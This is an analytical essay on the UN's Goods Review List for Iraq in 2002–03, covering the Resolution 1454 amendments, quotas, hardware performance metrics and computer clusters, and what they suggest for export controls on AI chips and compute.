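Weapons inspectors had been absent from Iraq since December 1998, except for a yearly IAEA visit to count declared nuclear material, which the agency said was no substitute for proper inspections. The inspectors were better qualified to judge whether a machine was making medicines or something else.

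Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, where its teams recorded what each building was for and checked equipment that earlier inspectors had tagged. These inspections were a far stronger check than reviewing paperwork in New York, but they ran alongside the Goods Review List for less than four months.

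GAO concluded that the Committee's oversight, especially by the American and British members, had limited Iraq's ability to buy military and dual-use goods. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Defenders of the controls can cite both findings, but these concern more than a decade of sanctions and inspections, and the list was in use for less than nine months of that time. Annan's more modest claim gives the list itself better support. He said the new procedures were open and predictable, and that they freed many goods that Committee members used to put on hold.

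### The end of the list

The UN withdrew its staff from Iraq on 18 March 2003, two days before the US-led invasion began, and Annan suspended the programme. On 28 March the Council passed resolution 1472, which let him run the programme without Iraq's government for an initial 45 days. He could prioritise approved contracts, starting with food and medicine, and redirect shipments that could no longer reach their destination.

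The Defense Contract Audit Agency and Defense Contract Management Agency (2003), which audit contracts for the Pentagon, examined the prices of 759 contracts that the UN had approved and funded but that suppliers had not delivered before the war. These were worth $6.9 billion and made up 10 per cent of such contracts by number and 60 per cent by value. That implies a total of about 7,600 contracts worth $11.5 billion, and that value is roughly twice that of all the holds in June 2002.

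Resolution 1483 of 22 May 2003 ended the embargo on civilian trade but kept the ban on arms. Almost exactly a year after the Council had adopted the list, suppliers no longer needed UN permission to sell Iraq a listed item. The resolution gave the UN six months to wind up the Oil-for-Food programme, and in November 2003 the UN handed what remained to the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led administration in Baghdad. The 661 Committee was dissolved at the same time.

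## Revising the list: Resolution 1454 and the problem of thresholds

The Council revised the Goods Review List only once, on 30 December 2002, seven and a half months after adopting it. Resolution 1454 made 38 numbered amendments, most of which brought more goods under review. The United States had pushed for the revision because Iraq was trying to buy nerve-gas antidotes that were not on the list. Some amendments corrected faults in the original entries, but others introduced new faults.

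### A deadline and an order for atropine

Resolution 1409 had required a review of the list by the end of November 2002, when the current phase of Oil-for-Food was due to expire. Kerr reports in *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised*, an Arms Control Association article, that Washington would support renewing the programme only if the Council also reviewed the list, with a view to adding items the United States wanted. Other members wanted to renew the programme for six months and leave the list unchanged. On 25 November, hours before the phase ended, the Americans insisted that the next phase last 90 days instead of 180. The Council could agree only on a nine-day extension, according to *US Insists On Linking Oil-For-Food Program With Revised Goods Review List* (2002), from the oil-industry newsletter MEES.

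The members compromised on 4 December. The UN Security Council's *S/RES/1447 (2002)* renewed the programme for 180 days but committed the Council to consider "necessary adjustments" to the list for adoption within 30 days, with regular reviews afterwards.

The immediate cause was atropine, a drug used in surgery that also works against nerve gas. In November it emerged that Iraq had asked Turkey for very large quantities of atropine and auto-injectors, according to MEED's *US pushes for more restrictions on Iraqi imports*. American officials feared that Iraq wanted to protect its own troops while using gas. But Iraq had already imported more than two million vials of atropine over five years with US approval, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Daily Alert (2002).

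Washington also asked to add jammers, radio-interception equipment and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, among other items. News reports differ on how many items were involved: CNN (2002) counted about 36, and Dawn's *Moscow opposes expansion of sanctions* (2002), an agency report in a Pakistani newspaper, about 60. The counts may differ only because several of the 38 amendments cover more than one product.

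### The vote

The Council adopted resolution 1454 by 13 votes to none, with Russia and Syria abstaining.

Russia objected to the entries on trucks. Sergey Lavrov, its ambassador, said that Iraq needed these vehicles for normal civilian transport in water, sanitation and oil refining, and that blocking them could disrupt food distribution. Russia also sold heavy trucks to Iraq. It had asked for them to be taken off the list, but the United States and Britain refused because they believed Iraq's army was using such trucks, according to CBS News. Lavrov said he had abstained rather than vetoed the resolution because the list was "not a denial list" and the Council would soon review it again.

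Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, thought the Council should be lifting the sanctions and complained that he had not had time to study the additions. This was a fair complaint, because the amendments were so technical. Exporters had even less time, because the changes took effect just after midnight on the night of the vote.

American and British diplomats called the amendments routine and necessary. Other diplomats, speaking anonymously, saw them as a sign that Washington and London were preparing for war, according to Fox News' *U.N. Security Council Votes for New Restrictions on Iraqi Imports*.

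Lavrov was right that listing a product did not ban it, but in practice the effect was close to a ban. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to resolutions 1447 (2002), 1472 (2003)* (2003), 179 contracts with listed items had gone to the 661 Committee by mid-April 2003. The Committee had approved only 21, mostly on condition of end-use verification. It had not necessarily refused the rest, since it could also ask for information. Even so, the diplomats who had spoken of a "Goods Rejection List" had a point, at least about goods that reached the Committee.

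### Goods that are dangerous only in bulk

The amendments in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454 (2002)* make more sense sorted by the fault they were meant to repair.

| Fault in the original list | Repair | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Some goods are harmless in small amounts | Quantity limits | Atropine, antibiotics, growth media |
| Buyers could order a listed product in parts | Entries for components | Pump casings, parts of valves |
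| Close substitutes fell just outside the line | Tolerances, named alloys, wider chemical families | 904L steel |
| Exemptions depended on the product's stated purpose | Deletion of the exemption | Weather radar |
| Some useful military equipment was missing or loosely described | Lists of physical features | Trucks, trailers, fast boats |

Hospitals need some atropine, so sending every order to the Committee would have hurt patients. The Council limited quantities instead, and OIP had to set "consumption rates" based on how much of each product Iraq's civilians typically used at different times of the year. The UN Secretariat approved orders within the rate, and only larger ones went to the Committee.

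The limits covered atropine stronger than 0.6 milligrams per millilitre, several other antidotes, auto-injectors and four antibiotics. They also covered organophosphate pesticides, which are chemically related to nerve agents, and activated carbon certified for absorbing chemical weapons agents. Grain shipments had a separate exemption for inorganic phosphides, up to 20 grams per tonne.

The new limit for growth media closed the loophole of ordering in small packages, since only the total quantity now mattered. The inspectors knew from experience that this total could be revealing. In the 1990s a former supplier told them which growth media Iraq had bought and how much, and they used this information to press Iraq into disclosing parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005).

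The two million vials of atropine come to about 400,000 a year. Iraqi hospitals were performing some 6,750 major operations a month in 2002, so that is about five vials for each major operation. Minor operations and insecticide poisonings would also use some of the supply. Whether the imports look like normal hospital use or the beginnings of a stockpile depends on how many of those cases one assumes.

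OIP introduced the limits on 1 March 2003, as annual quotas. By mid-May it had received 12 applications containing goods subject to quotas. The applications were worth $53 million in total, of which the quota goods made up only $1.2 million. Nearly all were well within the quotas, and OIP approved them. If the Council had simply listed the products, the Committee would have had to consider an item in all 12 applications.

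The one exception was an agricultural order for 50,000 kilograms of gentamicin powder, an antibiotic. Only the 5,800 kilograms or so above the annual quota had to go through review, so the quota was about 44,200 kilograms. If the powder was pure and an adult patient takes about 300 milligrams a day, the quota was enough for almost 150 million days of treatment. Treating an army of 400,000 for ten days would have used less than 3 per cent of it.

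Quotas work badly for products with a very large civilian use, because a military stockpile can fit within the normal civilian amount. They work better for auto-injectors, which civilians rarely need, but no quota could cover smuggled goods.

### Parts and near misses

The original entries for corrosion-resistant pumps and valves covered only complete products. On a literal reading, an Iraqi factory could have ordered the parts of a listed valve separately and assembled them. Resolution 1454 added pump impellers and casings, and the "wetted parts" of valves, meaning those that touch the chemical. It also added the doors and seals of large sterilisers, and the tanks and nozzles of machines that spray fine aerosols.

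The change made maintenance harder. Chemical plants and waterworks replace valve parts far more often than whole valves. Because the new entry set no minimum number or value, even a single replacement ball for a Monel valve needed the same review as the valve itself.

The wording on alloys changed less. The amendment added "+/- 2 percent" to the 40 per cent nickel threshold and to the figures in a second test, which covered alloys with more than 25 per cent nickel and 20 per cent chromium or copper. It also named two more alloys, 904L and CP40.

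The stainless steel 904L shows why this was needed. Its standard recipe is about 25 per cent nickel and 20 per cent chromium, almost exactly at the threshold. Mills cannot hit these figures exactly, so one batch might have 25.5 per cent nickel and the next 24.5. The original text covered the first batch but not the second, although both would resist acid equally well.

The tolerance is ambiguous, since "more than 40 +/- 2 percent" could mean more than 38 or more than 42. The drafters presumably meant 38. If so, they moved the threshold but left it just as sharp, and an alloy with 37.9 per cent nickel could still fall below it. Naming the alloys was the better fix, because a supplier can look up a name without testing the metal.

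A similar problem affected chemicals. Many entries describe a family of compounds with the same core structure but different side chains of carbon atoms. The original list covered only side chains with one to three carbons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for the same families, so a chemist could have ordered a close relative with four. Resolution 1454 removed this limit from eleven entries. In families that the list normally prohibited, short-chain compounds stayed banned and longer-chain ones now needed review. This seems a sensible compromise, as the longer-chain compounds are less proven as weapons and some have industrial uses.

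### Exemptions for civilian use

The amendments deleted the original list's exemptions for weather radar, airborne weather radar, and laser instruments that observe the atmosphere. They also added forecasting equipment and software to the list. The resolution contains no explanation for these changes, but military planners need good forecasts to predict where the wind will carry a cloud of gas or spores. Pilots and farmers also need good forecasts, and they use the same radar.

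Three missile entries had a related weakness, because they covered only components designed "for use in inertial navigation systems or in guidance systems of all types". A supplier could say its component was designed for something else, and an inspector in New York would have struggled to prove otherwise. Once the phrase was removed, the inspector only had to check the component's performance.

In December 2002 the Council mostly used technical performance, rather than intended use, to decide which goods needed review. Buyers can easily lie about intended use, but performance limits also restrict honest buyers. Those buyers would have been less affected if the Committee had approved more of the listed goods it reviewed.

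### Trucks, trailers and boats

The new entries for vehicles and boats list features, and which products they cover depends heavily on whether a product must have all of those features or just one.

A truck needed review if it had any of several features, including all-wheel drive, a payload of 20 tons or more, a reinforced chassis, or an engine of at least 370 horsepower. A low-bed trailer needed review only if it met every criterion on its list, including a height of 1.2 metres or less, a payload of at least 20 tonnes, and at least three axles. The table shows how these rules apply to hypothetical products.

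| Product | Needs review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small truck with four-wheel drive | Yes | All-wheel drive is enough by itself |
| Ordinary 10-ton truck, 300 horsepower | Unclear | Under the main limits, but its chassis might be able to carry a crane |
| Low trailer for 25 tonnes, three axles, all other tests met | Yes | It meets every test |
| The same trailer with two axles | No | It fails one test |
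| 16-metre workboat, 25 knots with 2 tons aboard | Yes | Over the limits for length, speed and load |
| 14-metre workboat, otherwise the same | No | Too short |

The second row is the most troubling. The entry also covers any truck chassis "capable of attachments such as hoists, cranes, drills", which includes a large share of the world's working trucks. According to MEED, Washington wanted to stop Iraq from turning large trucks into mobile rocket launchers. That is a reasonable aim, but a small four-wheel-drive truck used by a village clinic could hardly serve as one. Lavrov's objection was partly commercial, but he was right that the entry was too broad.

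The trailer entry has the opposite fault, since a manufacturer could avoid review by removing an axle. Al Bawaba's *Security Council tightens trade controls on Iraq* (2002) linked the boat entry to the bombing of an American warship off Yemen two years earlier. The bombers had used a small fibreglass boat that was probably too short to be covered by the new entry.

Changing the entries also meant that UNMOVIC's inspectors had to recheck 200 contracts to see whether they still contained listed items.

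### A record of doubtful cases

Until December 2002, the inspectors had to let through any product that looked useful for weapons but was covered by neither the list nor the arms ban, and no rule required anyone to record the omission.

Resolution 1454 told UNMOVIC and the IAEA to keep records of three kinds of case:

- a product that could be used in weapons of mass destruction or missiles, or could strengthen Iraq's conventional forces;
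- a product whose specifications left it unclear whether it was on the list;
- an order with possible military uses that was larger than its civilian purpose would normally require.

Recording a case did not delay the application, which went through review under the normal rules. The Council would look at the records when it next reviewed the list, and UNMOVIC saw them as a source of candidates for new entries. The 661 Committee could also ask Iraq to explain an apparent stockpile and ask OIP to investigate.

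This was probably the best idea in the resolution. The atropine dispute had begun with intelligence and press reports, and the Council then had a month to consider dozens of proposals. With a record of real applications, members could have seen how often a problem came up, which entries confused the inspectors, and how much an amendment would affect.

The record would have been one-sided, however, because two of its three categories concern goods that might need more control. Nobody had to record cases where listed pumps and valves turned out to be for ordinary waterworks, though these would have been evidence for loosening an entry. Under the resolution, OIP and the inspectors had to recommend changes that would speed up humanitarian supplies, but they did not have to collect evidence for such changes.

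The Council never used the records to revise the list. The first review was due in early March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, and the Council made no further amendments before it ended the embargo on civilian trade in May.

### Do control lists only grow?

A government worried about Iraqi weapons gains something from each addition to the list and loses very little. Restricting truck sales to Iraq hurt Iraqis and Russian exporters, but it did little harm to the United States, whose companies sold few trucks there. On this view, such a list will keep growing whether or not the additions are useful.

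The December revision fits this pattern. None of the 38 amendments simply removes an entry, and the only text deleted outright is exemptions and limiting phrases. In principle, additions and deletions were equally hard to make, since Russia could veto additions and the United States could veto deletions. But the United States had tied its additions to the renewal of a programme that fed most of Iraq, and the Council voted on all of them together, so Russia could not have blocked the truck entry without also vetoing the controls on nerve-gas antidotes.

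By mid-May 2003 the inspectors had found listed items in 284 applications, up from 108 at the end of October. Most involved vehicles and mobile cranes. Some of the increase must come from the larger number of applications reviewed, so the totals do not show how much the amendments added.

The case for revising a list is that buyers learn its limits and, if it never changes, can keep openly ordering whatever falls outside them. According to UNMOVIC's 2005 history, Iraq adapted when supplier countries tightened their export controls in the 1980s. It bought through chains of brokers with false end-user certificates, moved its orders to countries without controls, and stored excessive quantities of some goods in case the rules got stricter.

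Iraq clearly adapted to controls, but most of these methods had nothing to do with thresholds. Lengthening the list would not stop Iraq from using false certificates, for example. An amendment could address only the stockpiling, and the quotas did so. There is also no clear evidence that Iraq ordered goods just below the limits of the 2002 list. Atropine was simply missing from the list, and Iraq had been importing it since long before the list existed.

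The list therefore needed revising, but that need justified the quotas, the component entries and the named alloys much better than the truck entry. A fairer procedure would have let members vote on the amendments separately and made new entries expire unless the inspectors' records showed that those entries were identifying goods of concern.

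## How the 2002 list measured computers, and how that measure aged

A computer's speed depends on what it is calculating, so the Goods Review List gave each computer a single score, called composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Computers that scored above 28,000 Mtops needed review. The drafters had copied both the measure and the limit from the Wassenaar list of December 2000. By May 2002, the US government had already raised its own limit for sales to Russia and China to almost seven times that figure.

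### The entries on computers and chips

Most of the entries are in the electronics and computer categories of the conventional section. The UN Security Council's list sets a numerical limit for some products and covers others regardless of their speed.

| Product | When it needed review |
|---|---|
| Complete digital computer | CTP above 28,000 Mtops |
| Processor chip | CTP of 6,500 Mtops or more, if it handles numbers of 32 bits or longer |
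| Board designed for combining processors | If the combined machine would exceed 28,000 Mtops |
| Graphics accelerator | If it draws more than 200 million three-dimensional vectors (short lines) a second |
| Equipment for linking separate computers | If it carries more than 1.25 gigabytes a second |
| Neural network chips | Always |
| "Neural", "optical" and "systolic array" computers | Always |

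The limit for a processor chip was less than a quarter of the limit for a complete computer, presumably because a buyer could put several chips into one machine. As a result, a computer built around one 7,000 Mtops processor was under the limit, but a spare processor for it needed review. The list also covered know-how for designing or making processors, starting at only 530 Mtops.

The list's missile section sets no minimum speed for computers, because a missile's guidance computer can be slow but has to survive the flight. The section covers computers designed for missiles if they are ruggedised, hardened against radiation or rated for extreme temperatures.

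The list did not require a separate review of every computer built into another machine. If a computer was essential to a larger machine and made up no more than 35 per cent of its value, the reviewer classified the larger machine instead. A $50,000 computer inside a $200,000 machine tool would not have needed its own review, but an $80,000 one could have.

The entry for "neural computers" would probably not cover today's AI chips. It describes hardware that can change the strength and number of connections between its own components, based on earlier data. Today's AI chips are mostly large collections of arithmetic units, and software stores a neural network's connection strengths as numbers in memory. Google's AI chips pass data through a grid called a systolic array, but they do not meet the list's definition of that term, which requires the user to be able to control the data at the level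 of single logic gates.

The entry for neural network chips uses that term without quotation marks. The list's special definitions apply only to terms in quotation marks, so this one keeps its everyday meaning, which today would include any chip made for running neural networks, however slow. The drafters probably did not intend this, since such chips were rare in 2002.

### Calculating CTP

The calculation has three steps and starts with the computing element, the smallest part of a computer that can produce the result of a calculation.

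1. Find the element's rate, R, in millions of calculations a second. For floating-point numbers (roughly, numbers with a decimal point), R is the rate of additions or multiplications, whichever is faster. For whole numbers, it is only a third of the rate of additions.
2. Multiply R by a factor for word length, L = 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the number of bits in each number. The result is the element's theoretical performance, TP.
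3. Add the elements together. If they share memory, CTP = TP1 + 0.75 × (TP2 + TP3 + … + TPn), starting with the fastest.

The word-length factor, L, is larger for longer numbers, which allow more precise results. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. If an element can handle several lengths, the reviewer uses the one that gives the highest score.

Suppose a processor runs at 1 gigahertz, or a thousand million cycles a second, and completes one 64-bit floating-point addition in each cycle. R is then 1,000 and L is 1, so the processor scores 1,000 Mtops. If it can also complete a multiplication in the same cycle, the multiplier counts as a second element and the score rises to 1,750.

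A larger computer might have many elements of 1,000 Mtops each, all sharing memory. With 37 elements, it would score 1,000 + 0.75 × 36,000 = 28,000 Mtops. Only computers above 28,000 Mtops needed review, so a 38th element would put the computer on the list.

A different rule applied to elements with separate memories if specially designed hardware linked them. The percentage of each extra element's performance that counted fell as the machine grew, from 75 per cent for the second element to 30 per cent from the 257th onwards. Links slower than 20 megabytes a second reduced the percentage further, except for the first twelve elements if those elements were fast. The table shows the effect for elements of 1,000 Mtops.

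| How the elements are connected | Which element takes the total above 28,000 Mtops |
|---|---|
| Shared memory | 38th |
| Separate memories, special links of 20 megabytes a second or more | 39th |
| Separate memories, special links of 10 megabytes a second | 72nd |
| Separate computers on an ordinary office network | None |

The declining percentages account for the time that processors working on one task spend waiting for each other's results, which means a hundred of them are rarely a hundred times as fast as one. But the formula ignores the task and the quality of the software, which both greatly affect the waiting time. The reviewer also had to assume that elements could work simultaneously if the manufacturer claimed so in a manual or brochure.

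### Computers on a network

The last row of the table shows the largest gap in the method. Under the technical note on CTP, reviewers could not add up elements joined by local or wide area networks, or by any link that relied on software. A thousand ordinary computers of 1,000 Mtops each were therefore still rated separately, even if their owner ran them as one machine. With fast special links, the same thousand would have scored about 353,000 Mtops together, more than twelve times the limit.

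Without this rule, enough desktop computers on a university's network would have counted as a listed supercomputer. The rule was also practical because a reviewer in New York could not tell from a contract how the buyer would connect the machines.

The entries for linking equipment and boards did little to restrict clusters of ordinary computers. The entry for linking equipment set a limit of 1.25 gigabytes a second, ten times the speed of Gigabit Ethernet, a fast office network in 2002, and it exempted network cards. The entry for boards covered only those specially designed for combining processors, which such clusters do not need.

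The nuclear section was stricter because its item 69, which also set a limit of 28,000 Mtops, explicitly included clusters assembled with off-the-shelf networking. The IAEA could therefore have found that a cluster below the conventional section's limit was listed.

This worked only if the supplier sold the machines as a cluster. If Iraq had bought a thousand desktop computers for its schools in ten separate contracts, a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to apply item 69. Iraq could have bought a supercomputer this way, much as it could have ordered growth media in small tubs.

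### What today's hardware would score

Applying the formula to current hardware shows how much more powerful computers have become since 2002. The figures are round numbers for typical devices.

AI accelerators are the chips that data centres use to train and run AI models. One with an advertised speed of 10^15 16-bit operations a second would rate 1,000 million Mtops before any adjustment. The word-length factor halves this to 500 million. If all the chip's arithmetic units share memory, the 0.75 factor reduces it to about 375 million Mtops, more than 13,000 times the 2002 limit for a whole computer.

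To simplify, this calculation uses the advertised peak speed, counts additions and multiplications separately, and ignores the full credit for the first element, which hardly matters when there are thousands of elements. Counting each paired multiplication and addition as one operation would halve the result, but it would still be thousands of times the limit.

A phone would also exceed the limit. If its graphics processor performs 10^12 32-bit operations a second, the same method gives 500,000 Mtops, about 18 times the limit. The formula leaves out elements that only control a display, but graphics processors in modern phones can also do general calculations. Even without a graphics processor, the phone would be over the limit. Two main processor cores, each running at 3.5 gigahertz and completing four 32-bit additions and four multiplications per cycle, would score just over 30,000 Mtops.

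A phone might still have avoided review as a computer, because the list treated a standard computer inside telecommunications equipment as part of that equipment. This exemption would not have covered a laptop with the same chips.

### How the limits rose

The United States revised its limits on computer exports throughout the 1990s. It sorted countries into four tiers, with separate limits for each. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report to the US Senate, American companies needed no licence to sell computers of any speed to Western Europe or Japan. Iraq was in the fourth tier, for which exports of high-performance computers were "essentially prohibited". The debate was mostly about the limit for the third tier, which included Russia, China, India and Israel.

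| Date | US licensing limit for the third tier |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports the last of these increases. The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The table leaves out some smaller changes. US presidents revised the computer limits at least seven times between 1993 and January 2002.

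The Goods Review List used the August 2000 limit. A Russian company could buy an American computer of 100,000 Mtops without a US licence, but under the list it needed the 661 Committee's approval to sell a computer of that speed to Iraq. A stricter limit for Iraq was easy to defend, but this one was the Wassenaar Arrangement's general limit, not one set specifically for Iraq.

Other computer entries were out of date when the Council voted. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of the changes made to the List of Dual-Use Goods* (2002) describes its list as of 6 May 2002, eight days before the vote. Wassenaar's members had deleted the entry for graphics accelerators and one for fast-reacting operating systems, but the Iraq list kept both. They had also relaxed a limit for programmable chips, but the Iraq list kept the old figure. They had taken digital computers off their lists of especially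 sensitive goods as well. The simplest explanation is that the drafters worked from the December 2000 edition and never checked it against the new one.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement then changed the 28,000 Mtops limit in December 2002, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2002). The summary does not give the new figure, which was almost certainly higher.

Desktop computers were also catching up with the list's limits. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for the US Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) put most new desktop models of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops. The Iraq list was no longer in force by then, but most of these models' processors would have exceeded its limit for a single chip, and three of the fastest sharing memory would have exceeded its limit for a whole computer.

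Wassenaar's members soon replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the United States adopted in 2006. The US Commerce Department published a guide to APP that year, and *Back to Bits* (2025), a paper on measuring computing performance, cites that guide. APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies their rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or a trillion weighted operations a second. The US limit rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 29 by 2021.

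Critics of the computer controls often treated their faults as one problem, but there were three, and each needed a different remedy.

### A limit that goes out of date

A fixed limit covers more and more ordinary products as computers get faster. Reaching 28,000 Mtops took a supercomputer in the mid-1990s but only a few desktop processors by 2004. The obvious remedy is to raise the limit regularly, as the United States did.

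Deciding how far to raise the threshold is difficult. The usual American argument was that if foreign companies already sold computers of a certain speed, a US licence requirement would only cost American companies sales. GAO accepted that foreign availability mattered but found the presidents' justifications inadequate. US law required them to assess all military uses of computers at the new speeds, and the two reports of 2000 covered only some. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made the same criticism of the January 2001 increase.

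A computer's availability also has little to do with how dangerous it is. If a weapons calculation needed a 20,000 Mtops computer in 2000, it still needed one in 2004, when such computers were much easier to buy. A government that raises its limit to keep up with the market therefore allows sales it used to consider dangerous, but if it leaves the limit alone, it eventually has to review sales of office equipment.

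It was also unclear how fast a computer had to be to pose a danger. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion depends heavily on secret data from real tests. Few countries have such data. Iraq had never tested a nuclear weapon, so a faster computer would have helped its engineers less than it would have helped Russia's or China's. The 1998 study behind the US limits acknowledged that nobody had enough information to say which countries could make good use of such computers.

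The argument from availability was weaker for Iraq than for China because the UN embargo bound every country. If the 661 Committee refused a sale, a foreign competitor could not legally make it instead. Smugglers could still evade the embargo, though, and a desktop computer was much easier to smuggle than a power station turbine.

### A score that misdescribes machines

By 2000, US government experts and the computer industry agreed that CTP, the score used to set the limit, was "outdated and invalid", according to GAO. One of their complaints was that it did not account for new processor designs, a flaw that raising the limit would not fix.

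Some of the reasons are visible in the formula. It counts how fast the arithmetic units could work if they never had to wait for data. Two computers with the same units get the same CTP, even if one has much faster memory and finishes real work in half the time. The formula also rates a computer on whichever type of calculation scores highest, whether or not the buyer can use it. Because L is still 1/2 for 16-bit numbers, a chip that performs four times as many 16-bit operations as 64-bit ones scores twice as high on the 16-bit operations, even though 16-bit numbers are too imprecise for most physical simulations.

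APP corrected this for simulations by counting only 64-bit arithmetic, but this made it a much worse measure for AI, which mostly uses shorter numbers. The accelerator that scores 375 million Mtops under CTP would score zero under APP if it had no 64-bit arithmetic. APP was a reasonable measure in 2006, when the users governments worried about were designing weapons. US chip rules have counted shorter numbers again since October 2022. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that their formula multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers.

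The old entry for graphics accelerators had the same weakness. It measured how quickly a chip could draw lines ten pixels long, which was a sensible test when the chips were used to draw pictures. Graphics chips later became the main hardware for AI because they can do many simple calculations at once, and drawing speed is a poor measure of that ability.

### Small computers that add up

Even a perfect measure of single machines would not account for a buyer who connected many small ones. In May 1999 a technical committee advising the US Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the limit the United States set in August 2000 and the UN copied for Iraq. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure and warned that ignoring clusters "leads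 to a false sense of security".

Clusters also existed outside rich countries. GAO's report includes a photograph of one at a research centre in India. Another Indian facility, which the US government had listed as a risk for diverting goods to weapons programmes, advertised that it had designed its own system.

Officials at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. A commercial supercomputer came with software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between them. Without that software, the operators of a home-made cluster had to do this work by hand. Some problems are also hard to divide between slowly connected machines. The controls on single computers therefore still made computing less efficient for a buyer such as Iraq and required more skilled labour, but a well-staffed laboratory could manage this.

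The Commerce Department's advisers had looked at three other ways of measuring a computer, and GAO found that none would have solved the problem of clusters. GAO recommended that a panel of experts study the question. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already reviewing it, but they provided no documents about the review when GAO asked for them. The later APP measure kept the rule against adding up the performance of computers on ordinary networks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current US chip controls cannot by themselves stop a buyer from combining slower chips.

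A better formula could not have solved this, because a reviewer needed to know how many computers the buyer already had, what it planned to connect them with and whether other orders were on the way. Resolution 1454 introduced an inspectors' record of suspiciously large orders, which came closest to collecting this information. A small institute's order for a thousand computers would have been an obvious candidate, but recording it would not have stopped the sale.

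## Defining controlled compute: what goes on the list

Anyone drafting a control list for AI hardware faces much the same task as the drafters of the Goods Review List, but with products that change faster. They must define controlled compute, meaning computing hardware, or access to it, that a rule makes subject to review or limits because of its use for AI. They must also choose what to list, how to measure it, where to set the limit, how to add up small purchases, what to exempt and how to revise the result. The US government has been making these choices for its own export controls since October 2022 and has reversed several of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out different choices. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that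 wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability.

### What to list

A chip is the AI product most like the corrosion-resistant valve on the Iraq list. It has a data sheet, it physically crosses borders, and a reviewer can classify it without knowing what the buyer wants it for. It is also much harder to make than a valve. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines.

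But one chip can't train a powerful model. Training one takes many chips working together, and the buyer decides how many after delivery. The draft treaty therefore regulates clusters, meaning any large enough group of chips that could run or train AI. It leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, because there is no clear line between AI chips and others.

A company can also rent computing power without buying a chip. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, advised that selling computing time over a network was not subject to those controls. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law-firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could therefore use them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau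 of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. (Following an executive order, the rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout. In the draft treaty, superintelligence means AI that could destroy humanity.)

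A training run is more directly connected to the danger than a chip is. The draft treaty bans runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the finished model can do, but they limit operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Training runs are harder to cover with a control list because a licensing officer never sees one, so someone has to be inside the data centre or trust its records.

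On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department controlled two AI models by name. It told Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, that it needed a licence before exporting Mythos and Fable to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

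Naming a product avoids measurement problems and takes effect immediately. But other developers could not tell from the order whether their next model would need a licence, and the government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Suppliers to Iraq had much the same complaint about holds before 2002.

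The United States also had a general entry for models but never enforced it. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added the entry to control the unpublished weights (learned numbers) of certain models. BIS deleted it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

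Chips and clusters look like the best things to list. This is partly an inference from Iraq, where the inspectors reviewed applications in about four working days because most entries on the Goods Review List described physical products. The reason to add clusters is that the danger from AI depends on the total amount of compute.

### How to measure it

The US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

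TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can complete per second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations. Bit length is the length, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied.

Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl. Its TPP is the number of trillions multiplied by the bit length, or 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second, but each number is half as long, so the score is the same. CTP, the measure in the Iraq list, weighted operations on short numbers more heavily than TPP does.

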